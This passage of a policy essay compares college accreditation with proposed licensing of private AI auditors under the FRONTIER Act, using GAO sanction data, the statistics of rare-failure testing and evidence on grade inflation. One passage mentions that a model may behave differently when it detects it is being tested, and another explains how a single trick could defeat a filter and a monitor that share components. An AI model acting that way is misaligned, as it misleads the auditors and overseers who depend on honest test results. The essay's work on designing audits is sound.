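### Immunity for the auditor

A licence would also protect an IVO from lawsuits. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, people who suffered losses could not sue the IVO for negligence, however serious. They could sue only for death or serious physical injury (not property damage) caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

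Without immunity, the only applicants might be very large firms, because a small non-profit could not pay damages for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. But immunity removes a private check on careless work. The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings, but the civil fines in the same section apply to developers, not IVOs. A careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence, so deterrence would depend heavily on one official's willingness to revoke it. A narrower immunity would leave IVOs liable for gross negligence, up to a cap on damages, and still give small firms some protection.

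The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs. The report would cover how many there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering, and how independent they are of the AI industry. This would give Congress regular evidence about the market from outside the department that licenses IVOs, but the office would not have to retest any models.

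### What happens when the verdict is bad

Under the July text, a developer that gets a bad report from its IVO faces no penalty comparable to the loss of student aid. The developer must answer the report, publish a redacted version and tell the government what it intends to do. It can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file a report, but not for leaving a weakness uncorrected.

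The government could step in only if the danger became imminent, in which case the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order. Disobeying the order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. Many serious weaknesses would not pose an imminent danger. If an IVO found that a model's safeguards were poor but saw no sign of an impending attack, the developer could keep selling the model.

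The bill thus controls who may examine the largest developers without making the examiner's approval a condition of doing business. Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. Not requiring approval does have one benefit, since an IVO that could shut a company out of the market would face enormous pressure to pass it, as college accreditors have for decades.

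According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They rate the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three bills.

Advocacy groups were divided over the July text. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on frontier AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but still wanted improvements. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This omission matters especially for the licensing system, because an employee of an IVO or a developer may be the first to know that an audit was a sham.

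### What the states have tried

ARI also objected to the bill's effect on state laws. The June draft would have let the federal government override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The July text was narrower but still barred states from placing new obligations on developers about catastrophic risk audits. By December, none of the three leading bills would have overridden stronger state laws, so state experiments may continue even if Congress acts.

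The most direct experiment is in Illinois, where SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares it with the laws of California and New York, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The first Illinois audits will give Congress some evidence on whether enough competent auditors exist, but probably not in time for the current bills.

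California's SB 813, which failed, would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, in the version that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries or damage that its model caused. The FRONTIER Act instead protects the auditor from lawsuits and leaves the developer exposed. This is better, because a developer that could escape liability with a certificate would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

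Connecticut has chosen to begin with a pilot, which suits a field this young because officials can see whether verifiers ever fail anyone before giving their verdicts significant consequences. In 1952, the federal government gave college accreditors' decisions such consequences before seeing whether accreditors would fail anyone.

### Voluntary certification

The VET AI Act, a Senate bill from John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, proposes a more cautious federal scheme. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidelines for testing and auditing AI systems. An advisory committee would recommend criteria for certifying the people and organisations that do this work.

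The VET AI Act's committee would recommend general criteria and leave someone else to apply them. NACIQI, by contrast, considers individual accreditors, so its members regularly face an organisation that wants a particular answer. Writing criteria is a sensible start, since there is no agreed definition of a competent AI auditor, but someone would still have to make the hard decisions about who meets them.

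A system close to the four-level design already exists, but without the government at the top. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use or development of AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Private certifiers audit companies against it. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for the certifiers, including the competence of their auditors. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States, examines the certifiers and accredits those that qualify.

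A government could add the missing level by recognising accreditation bodies and relying on certificates issued by the certifiers they accredit. This would be quick, because the organisations and their procedures already exist. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, and a company could have a well-run process for assessing risk and still release a model that helps people make weapons. If lawmakers treated the certificate as proof that a model is safe, they would repeat the mistake of people who read institutional accreditation as a guarantee of every programme.

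### The case for private examiners

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, makes the best-developed argument for licensing private examiners. It argues that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and cannot revise them quickly enough, and that letting companies regulate themselves would give the public no say over how much risk is acceptable.

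The proposed arrangement divides the work between the government and private regulators. The government sets the required outcome, for example that a model's safeguards should resist all but a very small share of attacks. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve this, and requires developers to hire one of them. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fall short, so they should not be able to win clients by being lenient.

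Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes a related proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met the standards of a government-authorised private body would gain protection from some lawsuits, and the government could withdraw authority from a body that did its job badly. The scheme would be less demanding for companies than compulsory licensing, but it would work only if the legal protection were valuable enough to attract them.

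Fathom makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that fixed rules will fail because AI is hard to measure and moves faster than the law. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers that are accountable for real-world results. Fathom is not a neutral judge of this model, since it has promoted it across the country, though it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

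Hadfield and Clark's argument depends on the government setting the outcome, which Congress has forbidden the Secretary of Education to do. The Department of Education's complaints about failing colleges that kept their accreditation therefore show what happens to a market of examiners when the government cannot define success. They are weaker evidence against an arrangement in which the government sets the outcome.

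Colleges' success in resisting federal standards should still worry supporters of private examiners. AI developers have far more money than colleges and could similarly argue that a single federal threshold would be crude and would let officials interfere with their products. A law that starts out like the FRONTIER Act could lose its strongest provisions within a few years.

Competition also requires enough examiners. With only two or three IVOs, developers would have little choice and the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence, but with twenty, developers could shop around for a lenient examiner. No one knows how many IVOs would provide both good service and discipline, which is a good reason for the yearly report on the market.

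### Where public examiners have the stronger case

Some tests may be unsuitable for private firms. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine regulatory regimes to work out who should examine advanced AI. They found that the best division of work between public and private bodies depends on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information is and how costly it is to verify a company's claims. All three factors favour more public involvement in the most serious AI tests.

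One proposal is for public bodies to take a direct part in safety-critical tests that require partial or full access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could review a company's governance and security, which resembles auditing in other industries, and run tests that only involve sending prompts to a model and reading the replies.

A thorough test of whether an AI model would help someone make biological weapons needs people who know which information is dangerous, and some of that knowledge is secret. The government already employs such people and has rules for handling what they know. A private auditor would need security clearances, and its detailed results would be worth stealing. If several competing firms ran the same test, each would be another place the information could leak from.

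A public examiner also has no clients to lose. But it may struggle to match the salaries developers pay, a new administration can change its priorities, and an error in its method could affect every developer at once. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States could need hundreds of staff for this work, as it does for nuclear safety.

The federal government has the beginnings of such a body in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company's June blueprint would combine this with federal versions of the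 California, New York and Illinois laws, which would override state law.

Some of the pressure for government control is about standards rather than who runs the tests. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked for binding safety standards set by the government and for compulsory, independent audits. It did not insist that public employees carry out the audits. A licence system could satisfy that request if the Under Secretary used the power to set minimum requirements.

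The July text has IVOs carry out the whole assessment of very large developers, including the most sensitive parts, though an IVO may subcontract work to specialists. Congress could instead reserve a few tests for CAISI, such as those involving biological weapons, and require IVOs to use its results. IVOs would still judge governance, security and everyday safeguards. A developer would then have at least one examiner that it could not choose or replace, and the government would have its own results to compare with the IVOs' reports.

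## What accreditors examine: procedures or results

Whatever method a government uses to approve AI auditors, it has to decide how much they should examine a developer's procedures and how much they should examine its results. College accreditors look at both. They review a lot of data on student outcomes, but the data seldom determine whether a college keeps its accreditation.

### From self-study to vote

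The WASC Senior College and University Commission (WSCUC), a California-based accreditor of four-year colleges, is the only accreditor with a complete public archive of its decision letters. Ithaka S+R's *What Commission Action Letters Reveal* (February 2026) uses that archive and describes how a review unfolds.

A WSCUC review follows the usual sequence of self-study, campus visit, team report and commission vote. Before the visit, the team reads the self-study and its supporting evidence and notes what to pursue on campus. Before the commission votes, the college can correct factual errors in the team's report or supply more evidence.

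The commission rarely withdraws accreditation and has several milder responses. If a college is close to breaching a standard, the commission can issue a formal notice of concern. If the college has breached one, the commission can impose a warning, probation or an order to show why the college should not lose its accreditation. The commission gives its reasons in a public letter and lists what the college must improve.

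An accreditor can criticise a college's results even in a favourable letter. In 2019 WSCUC renewed the accreditation of California State University, Los Angeles, for the full ten years and praised its progress on graduation and retention (the share of students who return the following year). In the same letter, WSCUC told the university to keep raising both.

WSCUC judged colleges in this period against 41 criteria. Ithaka S+R classed three as mainly about student outcomes and seven as about planning and continuous improvement. For criteria on planning, accreditors check whether a college has a working process. They can treat student outcomes the same way, and some require only that a college have its own method of assessing them. An accreditor can then confirm that a college studies its dropout rate every year without deciding whether the rate is acceptable.

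### Do sanctions follow poor results?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Higher Education* (2014) tested whether accreditors sanction the colleges whose students do worst. It combined accreditors' sanctions from October 2009 to March 2014 with federal data on about 6,000 colleges. In that period, accreditors sanctioned 621 colleges, about 8% of their members. They put 328 on probation and ended the accreditation of 66.

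No single figure measures a college's quality, so GAO's analysts combined several into one score. Graduation, dropout and retention rates influenced the score most. It also included the shares of borrowers who defaulted or postponed repayment, rapid growth in student aid, and problems the Department of Education had found in its own inspections. The analysts then compared the weakest and strongest quarters of colleges by how often accreditors had terminated them or put them on probation.

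Across all accreditors, there was no statistically significant difference in how often the strongest and weakest colleges were sanctioned. Among for-profit colleges, accreditors had sanctioned 8.3% of the strongest quarter and 6.4% of the weakest, a gap that chance could explain. The same method showed that accreditors sanctioned colleges with weak finances more often than those with strong ones, so it could detect a pattern.

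The overall result combines two groups of accreditors whose results differed. Regional accreditors each covered one part of the country and dealt mostly with public and non-profit colleges. National accreditors dealt mainly with for-profit schools, many of them vocational.

| Accreditors and colleges | Sanctioned, weakest quarter | Sanctioned, strongest quarter | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
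| Regional, public colleges | 3.9% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Regional, private colleges | 4.4% | 0.0% | Yes, at 90% confidence |
| National, private colleges | 7.7% | 6.2% | No |

Regional accreditors were more likely to sanction colleges with poor results, but about 96% of the weakest public colleges went through the whole period without probation or termination. National accreditors imposed these penalties more often, though the penalties had little relation to the federal outcome data.

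This is odd, because national accreditors often set numerical targets for their members, while regional accreditors typically let colleges define their own standards of academic quality. National accreditors may have enforced measures that the Department did not collect, such as job placement, or rejected weak schools when they first applied. They may also have set their targets too low to matter. GAO's data cannot separate these explanations, but they show that an accreditor can have a numerical standard and still issue sanctions that don't track the best available figures on results.

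The comparison is also limited because it counts every probation and termination, whatever the reason. A college with a poor graduation rate might appear in it because of its debts. GAO's analysts read the notices for the 127 probations and terminations of fiscal 2012 and found that 75 cited finances and 61 cited academic quality, with some citing both.

A 2022 study by Stig Leschly, who teaches at Harvard Business School, and Yazmin Guzman, a data analyst, found that fewer than 3% of accreditors' actions in federal records from 2012 to 2021 disciplined a college for poor student outcomes or weak academic programmes. College 101's *Report on Oversight of College Academic Quality by Higher Education Accreditors* summarises the study and puts the total at roughly 40,000 actions, while Cooper's *Accreditors rarely enforce student outcomes standards at colleges* gives nearly 32,000.

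That percentage is weaker evidence against accreditors than it looks, because the total includes decisions in a college's favour. An accreditor that renewed every good college and expelled every bad one would also have a low percentage if most of its members were good. Counting colleges instead of actions is a better test. The Christensen Institute, a think tank, reports that accreditors disciplined 11% of the 5,195 colleges in the study at least once for outcomes or academic quality. Of those colleges, 64% were small schools that award certificates, mainly in beauty and barbering.

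Accreditors took such action against only 83 of the 1,146 colleges with graduation rates below 40%, according to Cooper. That is about 7%, a lower rate than for the whole sample. Part of the difference is probably because the actions were concentrated on beauty and barber schools, where courses are short and students are more likely to finish. But that does not explain why more than 1,000 colleges with such low graduation rates faced no discipline over quality in ten years.

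College 101 campaigns on this subject, and Cooper discloses past paid consulting work for it, but their figures are consistent with GAO's. Only 1% of regional accreditors' activity was discipline over quality, and the disciplined colleges enrolled 2% of those accreditors' students. Regional accreditors chose reasonably well which colleges to sanction, but they imposed very few sanctions.

### Finance weighs more than learning

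The WSCUC letters show a similar pattern in more recent decisions. Ithaka S+R analysed 438 letters issued between 2014 and 2024 and classed a letter as negative if it contained a notice of concern or a sanction. Financial standards appeared in 88% of the negative letters and 62% of the positive ones, while student outcomes appeared in 42% of the negative letters and 60% of the positive ones.

WSCUC therefore raised student outcomes regularly, but more often as advice to a college it was approving than as part of a case against one. The archive covers one accreditor and leaves out colleges that had lost accreditation by the time of the study, so it may miss some of the worst cases.

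Accreditors have good reasons to care about a college's finances. A bankruptcy strands students partway through their degrees, and finances are easier to judge than academic quality. Accreditors told GAO that academic quality has few quantifiable indicators, whereas outside auditors check a college's annual accounts and people broadly agree on the signs of financial trouble. One national accreditor employed a full-time financial analyst. Experts told GAO in a later study that quality is particularly hard to measure in fields without something like a licensing exam.

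AI auditors will face the same temptation. They can check within hours whether a developer has a risk committee and whether it met, but they may need weeks and rare skills to find out whether a model's safeguards resist a determined attacker. An auditor under pressure to finish will tend to base its verdict on whatever it can establish without dispute.

More data may not be enough to change this. Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Accreditor Practices on Student Outcomes* covers regional accreditors that began using outcome data more systematically, for example by publishing dashboards or comparing each college with its peers. Because the accreditors started in different years, the researchers could compare colleges whose accreditor had already changed with those whose accreditor had not. The main analysis covered 2014 to 2023 and left out one accreditor that had started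 too early to provide a comparison.

Retention at four-year colleges rose by about half a percentage point after the change, or roughly 30 students at an average college. The gain was largest at first and shrank by about 0.2 points a year. Adopting several practices brought no clear extra benefit. Loan defaults also fell, but that result is less reliable because the two groups of colleges may already have had different trends before the change.

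Ithaka S+R's *Improving Oversight in Higher Education* reports that accreditors' presidents, interviewed for the same project, described outcome data as useful context that did not directly guide their decisions. The federal rule of October 2026 will push accreditors to look at more of this data. The gains will probably be small unless accreditors also decide what happens to a college with bad figures, a decision the Department cannot make for them.

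### The accreditors' defence

Accreditors deny that they ignore results. *How College Accreditors Miss the Mark on Student Outcomes* (2018), a Center for American Progress report critical of them, includes regional accreditors' arguments that federal data are often unreliable, that student bodies differ too much between colleges for a uniform test, and that outcome figures need broader context.

The argument about students has merit. Suppose two colleges each graduate 30% of their students. Colleges similar to the first, with similar students, also graduate 30%, while those similar to the second graduate 50%. A ranking by raw graduation rate would put the two colleges level, even though only the second looks weak.

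When GAO examined each outcome separately, it adjusted for the shares of students who were low-income, Black, Hispanic, over 25 or part-time. The relationship between outcomes and sanctions did not change, so these differences do not explain why national accreditors' sanctions were not linked to student outcomes, but the adjustment did not measure how well prepared students were academically. Comparing a college with its peers, as WSCUC now does, is a better response to differences among students than ignoring outcomes.

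A college can blame poor results partly on the education its students received before they enrolled. An AI developer has much less of an excuse, because it trains its own model and decides when to release it. Developers do have different users, and some attract more attackers than others, but an auditor can remove that difference by testing every model with the same attacks.

Accreditors also say they often correct problems without a sanction. An official at an association of accreditors told GAO that some accreditors would rather work with a struggling college than punish it. Some of this work is documented. In the WSCUC study, 104 of the 359 positive letters required a special follow-up visit. In 2023 the accreditor historically responsible for the mid-Atlantic states asked colleges for 81 extra reports because of their student achievement figures.

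Counts of sanctions leave out accreditors' informal pressure, so they understate what accreditors do. An AI auditor who persuades a developer to fix a dangerous flaw before release may likewise achieve more than one who publishes a failing verdict afterwards. But outsiders cannot tell quiet correction from inaction unless the examiner records the weakness, the remedy and the result of a retest. The small, fading gains in retention do not suggest that accreditors' informal pressure has been very effective.

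The remaining defence is that colleges have different missions and the official figures measure some of them poorly. The federal graduation rate in GAO's data covered only first-time, full-time students, so it left out many community college students, who often study part-time or return after a break. GAO also tried a broader dropout rate and found the same split between regional and national accreditors. In a CHEA survey, accreditors said that evidence of student learning plays a significant role in their formal decisions but does not always determine them.

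These are good arguments against a single national pass mark, but an accreditor could still set a minimum for colleges of a particular type and decide in advance what to do about those below it. The Center for American Progress reviewed the policies of 11 agencies and found that most collected many outcome measures every year. But regional accreditors' standards were unclear about how a poor result led to consequences, so even the weakest colleges could pass.

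### Three questions about an AI developer

An audit of a developer can try to answer three separate questions: whether the developer follows its own safety framework, whether the framework is adequate, and whether the model behaves safely under test.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test before each release whether the model helps with biological weapons, and not to release it if it scores above a stated limit. An auditor checks whether the developer follows the framework by confirming that staff ran the test on the right model before release and that managers respected the limit. An auditor who judges whether the framework is adequate has to decide whether the test is hard enough and the limit low enough. Someone has to give the model dangerous requests and examine its answers to learn how it behaves.

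A developer might follow a weak framework perfectly, or ignore a strong one and release a model that happens to pass its tests. In the second case, the next model could be much worse.

Buyers and lawmakers could easily confuse the different kinds of audit, because all of them may end in a written finding that the developer is satisfactory.

| Kind of audit | Does the developer follow its framework? | Is the framework adequate? | Does the model behave safely under test? |
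|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Only where the framework is part of the management system | No | No |
| Compliance audit | Yes | No | Only if the auditor repeats the tests that the framework promises |
| Adequacy assessment | Only if the assessor also checks compliance | Yes | Only if the assessor runs tests or can verify the developer's |

The annual audit in the July text of the FRONTIER Act is a compliance audit. It shares a weakness with the accreditation of colleges that set their own goals for student achievement, which is that an organisation can pass by promising little. The bill's licensed verifiers would assess adequacy as well as compliance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a developer's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, which would make a weak framework easier to spot.

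Tests of a model also miss weaknesses elsewhere in the company. A model might refuse every dangerous request, but if the company leaves it open to theft, a thief could remove the safeguards.

### Measuring results

To verify outcomes at an AI developer, an auditor would need, at a minimum, to re-run the developer's own evaluations, attack its safeguards and trace real incidents.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests. To check this, the auditor needs the same version of the model, the same requests and settings, and the rules for deciding what counts as a refusal. If the auditor repeats the test and gets 97%, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The auditor should then write 1,000 new requests of similar difficulty. A much lower refusal rate on these would suggest that the original figure depended on the model's familiarity with the test. Brundage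 and colleagues think auditors should be able to choose the measures, not just confirm a result on a test the company picked.

Testing safeguards requires people who are good at breaking them. These testers should attack the product as customers use it, with its filters and monitoring switched on, because a laboratory copy may behave differently. The auditor records how many attempts succeeded, how long the first success took and how much the product's answers would have helped a real attacker. After the developer fixes a weakness, the testers try variations of the earlier attack, since a filter may block its exact wording but miss a paraphrase.

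To trace an incident, an auditor works backwards from something that went wrong. If a user obtained working malware from a model, the auditor would use the logs to find out whether a filter examined the request, whether an alert reached staff, and how long the account stayed open. This checks both procedures and results, because it shows whether the procedures worked when the company needed them.

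A developer's known incidents include only the failures it detected, so the auditor should also draw a random sample of conversations that nobody flagged. GAO criticised the Department of Education for relying mainly on evidence that accreditors had chosen. Department officials admitted that an accreditor could easily hide awkward documents. GAO suggested examining samples that the accreditors had not selected, and AI auditors should likewise insist on samples that the developer has not selected.

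### Why tests cannot rule out rare disasters

A college produces many results every year. With 2,000 students in an entering class, chance moves the graduation rate by only about two percentage points. Many AI failures, such as writing insecure software, are common enough to measure the same way, but the failures that worry governments most may be too rare.

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time someone tests it, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this chance is below 5% for some value of *p*, a clean run of *n* trials lets the auditor rule out that value with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate the auditor cannot rule out is therefore the one that satisfies

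(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. The auditor needs about 300,000 clean trials to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, and a single failure raises that requirement to about 474,000. If each trial took a skilled attacker an hour, 300,000 of them would take about 150 working years, so a computer would have to run nearly all of them.

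Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 may not be low enough. If people made a million serious attempts in a year to get help with a weapon, about ten would succeed.

When testing is automated, a program has to mark the answers, and it can make mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, the auditor needs 600,000 trials with no detected failure, instead of 300,000, to reach the same conclusion. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people will have to read about 300 false alarms for every 300,000 trials.

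The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is the hardest condition to meet. Rewording 100 requests 3,000 times each produces 300,000 trials, but they are far from independent, because a filter that catches one version will probably catch most of the others. Real attackers also search for a weakness rather than choosing requests at random, and once they find one they can reuse and share it. A safeguard could pass 300,000 ordinary trials and then fail nearly every time against one new attack.

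A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and developers keep changing their products. Strictly, each important change to the model or its filters restarts the count. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Auditors could reduce the number of trials by testing layers of protection separately. Suppose a request must get past a filter and then a separate monitor before it can do harm. Showing directly that the pair fails less than once in a million requests would take about three million clean trials. Showing that each layer fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials per layer, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million.

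The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the filter and the monitor rely on the same model, one trick may defeat both, and the true rate could be close to one in 1,000. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this. An auditor would have to examine how the developer built the layers, who maintains them and whether they share components, and then try attacks meant to beat both at once.

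### What evidence about procedures can and cannot replace

Evidence about procedures is most useful where an auditor cannot run enough realistic trials, as when the risk is that a company's models cause mass deaths. The auditor can still find out whether staff investigate near misses, whether someone outside the product team can stop a release, and whether the company retests its safeguards after a change. These facts are relevant to situations that no test has covered, but they do not give a failure rate, and an auditor should not present them as if they did.

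Procedures also help ensure that the model tested is the one people use. A perfect score is weak evidence about a product if the company tested one version of the model and released another. Checking release records and access controls is the only practical way to rule this out for every release.

An auditor should not accept a written procedure in place of a result it could have measured. If a developer has a filter against weapons requests, the auditor should test it by attacking it, and if skilled attackers get through easily, the verdict should be unfavourable however good the written policy is. WSCUC's letters often treated poor student outcomes as something for an approved college to work on, and an AI auditor could do the same by listing successful attacks as recommendations in a favourable report.

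The timing of audits should reflect the difference too. Brundage and colleagues propose thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of what changes fastest. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

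An auditor should also decide before testing begins how it will respond to a bad result. For example, it could announce that it will refuse approval if a team of a given size gets usable weapons advice from the model within 100 hours. A developer could still argue that the limit is too strict, but it would have to do so before anyone knew whether its model had passed.

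## Grade inflation and its counterpart in AI audits

Fixing a pass mark before testing begins only helps if developers can't make a high score easier to reach. If they can, more models will pass without becoming any safer. Colleges have had this problem with grades for decades. Their teachers award the grades that help decide which students stay and finish, so a college can raise its completion rate by grading more generously. American colleges usually convert letter grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for a fail, and average them into a grade point average (GPA).

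### Sixty years of rising grades

Rojstaczer and Healy (2010) estimate in *Grading in American Colleges and Universities* that college grades have risen nationwide by roughly 0.1 GPA points per decade since the 1960s. They later collected letter grades from more than 200 four-year colleges and found that 43% were A's, 28 percentage points more than in 1960 (KUNC's *Study* (2011)). The median college GPA rose from 3.01 in 2012 to 3.28 in the early 2020s, according to a federal survey cited by The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet. At the University of Virginia, the average undergraduate GPA has risen from 3.24 to 3.61 since 2010 (The Cavalier Daily's *Undergraduate cumulative GPA average reaches 3.61 amid national grade inflation trend* (2026)).

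Higher grades could mean that students have improved. Inflated grades can also remain useful, because if every grade rises by the same amount, the best students still have the best grades. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation continues in US colleges* describes a 2013 study which found that high grades predicted success after college as well as they ever had.

That defence works when grades are used to rank people, but not when they decide who passes. When all grades rise, some students who would once have failed now pass. An AI audit usually compares a model with a fixed limit rather than with other models, so inflation would do more damage to audits than to an employer choosing between graduates.

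### Same exam, better grade

*Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (Denning, Eide and colleagues, 2022) compared national surveys of people due to finish high school in 1992 and in 2004. Among those who went to college, the share who earned a bachelor's degree within eight years rose from 48.7% to 52.5%. But the later students had slightly lower maths scores before college, and their colleges had slightly more students per teacher. Changes in such factors would have predicted a fall in completion of 1.9 percentage points.

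First-year grades, however, had risen from an average of 2.44 to 2.65. When the researchers added grades to the calculation, grades accounted for 3.57 points of the 3.77-point rise in completion, or 95%. The researchers do not treat this as proof that higher grades caused the rise, because a student's grades also depend on things like the choice of college. But grades do affect graduation directly, because colleges generally dismiss students whose GPA stays below a minimum, typically 2.0, and 11% more students were above that level in the later survey.

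Better evidence that standards fell comes from a public liberal arts college where two compulsory science courses reused their final exams. Between 2001 and 2012, nine of the twelve exams in each course were identical to one from another year. Machines or teams of teachers marked them. Among students with the same score on the same exam, those who entered the college a year later got course grades about 0.06 points higher. Over ten years that would add 0.6 points, more than the difference between a B and a B+.

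This evidence comes from only one college, and the exam counted for at most about a quarter of the course grade, so students may have improved at coursework that the exam did not test. At nine large public universities, grades also rose among students with the same admissions test scores, home postcode, subject and first-semester courses. Those universities had no common exam, so better learning could also explain the rise there. Easier grading is still the most likely explanation for much of the rise in completion, given these results and other research showing that students spent less time studying.

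### Harvard's attempt to reverse it

Harvard's student handbook reserves an A for work of "extraordinary distinction". A's made up 24% of grades at Harvard College in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025). Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, also surveyed faculty, and about half of those who responded said they could not give students the grades they had earned.

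Teachers compete for students, because popular courses secure teaching work for graduate students and can bring a department new posts. They also worry about student evaluations, which became compulsory after a 2008 vote. Harvard's own analysis found that grades had only a small effect on evaluation scores, but teachers believed the effect was larger and graded more generously. Students do not seem to be working less, since they reported 6.3 hours a week outside class per course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015.

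So many students received A's that grades became a poor way to rank them. Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) notes that eligibility for the highest honours came to depend on GPAs calculated to five decimal places. Employers and graduate schools told Harvard that its transcripts no longer gave them useful information, so they relied on personal contacts, which favoured well-connected students.

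In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap the number of A's in each course at 20% of the students plus four, starting in autumn 2027 (Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*). A class of 10 can have six A's and a class of 100 can have 24. Across the college, about 34% of grades could be A's. The cap doesn't cover A-minuses, so some of the inflation may move down one grade.

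The faculty also voted to award honours by average percentile rank instead of GPA. A student who ranks *r*th from the bottom in a class of *n* gets (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1). Someone who comes third in a class of 11 ranks ninth from the bottom and scores 0.8, however generously the teacher marks.

The share of A's had already dropped to 53.4% in autumn 2025, according to Fox News, citing the student newspaper, which attributed the drop to Claybaugh's report. Publicity and persuasion may therefore have some effect, though this is one term's data and reforms at other colleges have faded.

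AI has given students a new way to raise their grades. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, studied grades at a Texas research university from 2018 to 2025 and linked a sharp increase in A's to AI use. He told Axios that some C students had become A students (*The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework*, 2026). Claybaugh recommends in-person exams, which restore some control over what the grade measures.

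### What accreditors did about credit

Colleges can also inflate the number of credits they give for a course. By tradition, one credit hour stands for one hour in class and two hours of preparation each week for a semester. Federal student aid depends on how many credits a student takes, so a college that awards too many can draw more aid for less teaching.

The Education Department's Inspector General reviewed how the three largest regional accreditors, whose 2,222 colleges received more than $60 billion in student aid, handled credit hours. None of the three defined a credit hour or set minimum requirements for assigning credits, Tighe told Congress (*Statement of Kathleen S. Tighe*, 2010). Two of them replied that what students learned mattered more, but they had set no minimum for that either. One of these two, the Higher Learning Commission, told its reviewers to check that credits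 were "reasonably within the range of good practice" (*Federal Compliance Program*, Higher Learning Commission).

The commission's review of the for-profit American InterContinental University showed how little this restrained it. The university gave nine credits for single courses, according to Big Education Ape's *What Got the ED Dept. So Mad About American InterContinental University* (2010), which reposted an analysis of the Inspector General's memo. Under the traditional semester formula, nine credits represent about 405 hours of classes and homework. The commission called the university's credit policy "egregious" but accredited it anyway. The Inspector General asked the Department to consider limiting or ending the commission's recognition. The Department found that the case was not isolated, and in May 2010 the commission accepted a corrective plan to avoid formal action.

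Sylvia Manning, the commission's president, defended it at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. Her reviewers had spotted the excess credit without a written definition. She said later events had shown that the commission's approach to the university worked. She argued that experts using their judgement demand more of colleges than minimum thresholds do, and that a credit hour doesn't measure whether a student learned anything.

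She was right about the credit hour, but the reviewers' judgement did not stop the commission from approving a policy it considered egregious, and a written minimum would have made the approval harder to justify. Minimums are not enough on their own either. In 2002–03 the Inspector General examined two national accreditors that did define a credit hour and set minimum graduation and job placement rates. At both, flaws in the calculation made colleges' rates look better than they were.

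Accreditation rules can now affect how much work a course involves. Claybaugh writes that Harvard's accreditation requires 12 hours of work for each four-credit course, and that most courses are not far short of that. She mentions no accreditation requirement for how teachers grade the work.

### Did accreditation cause the inflation?

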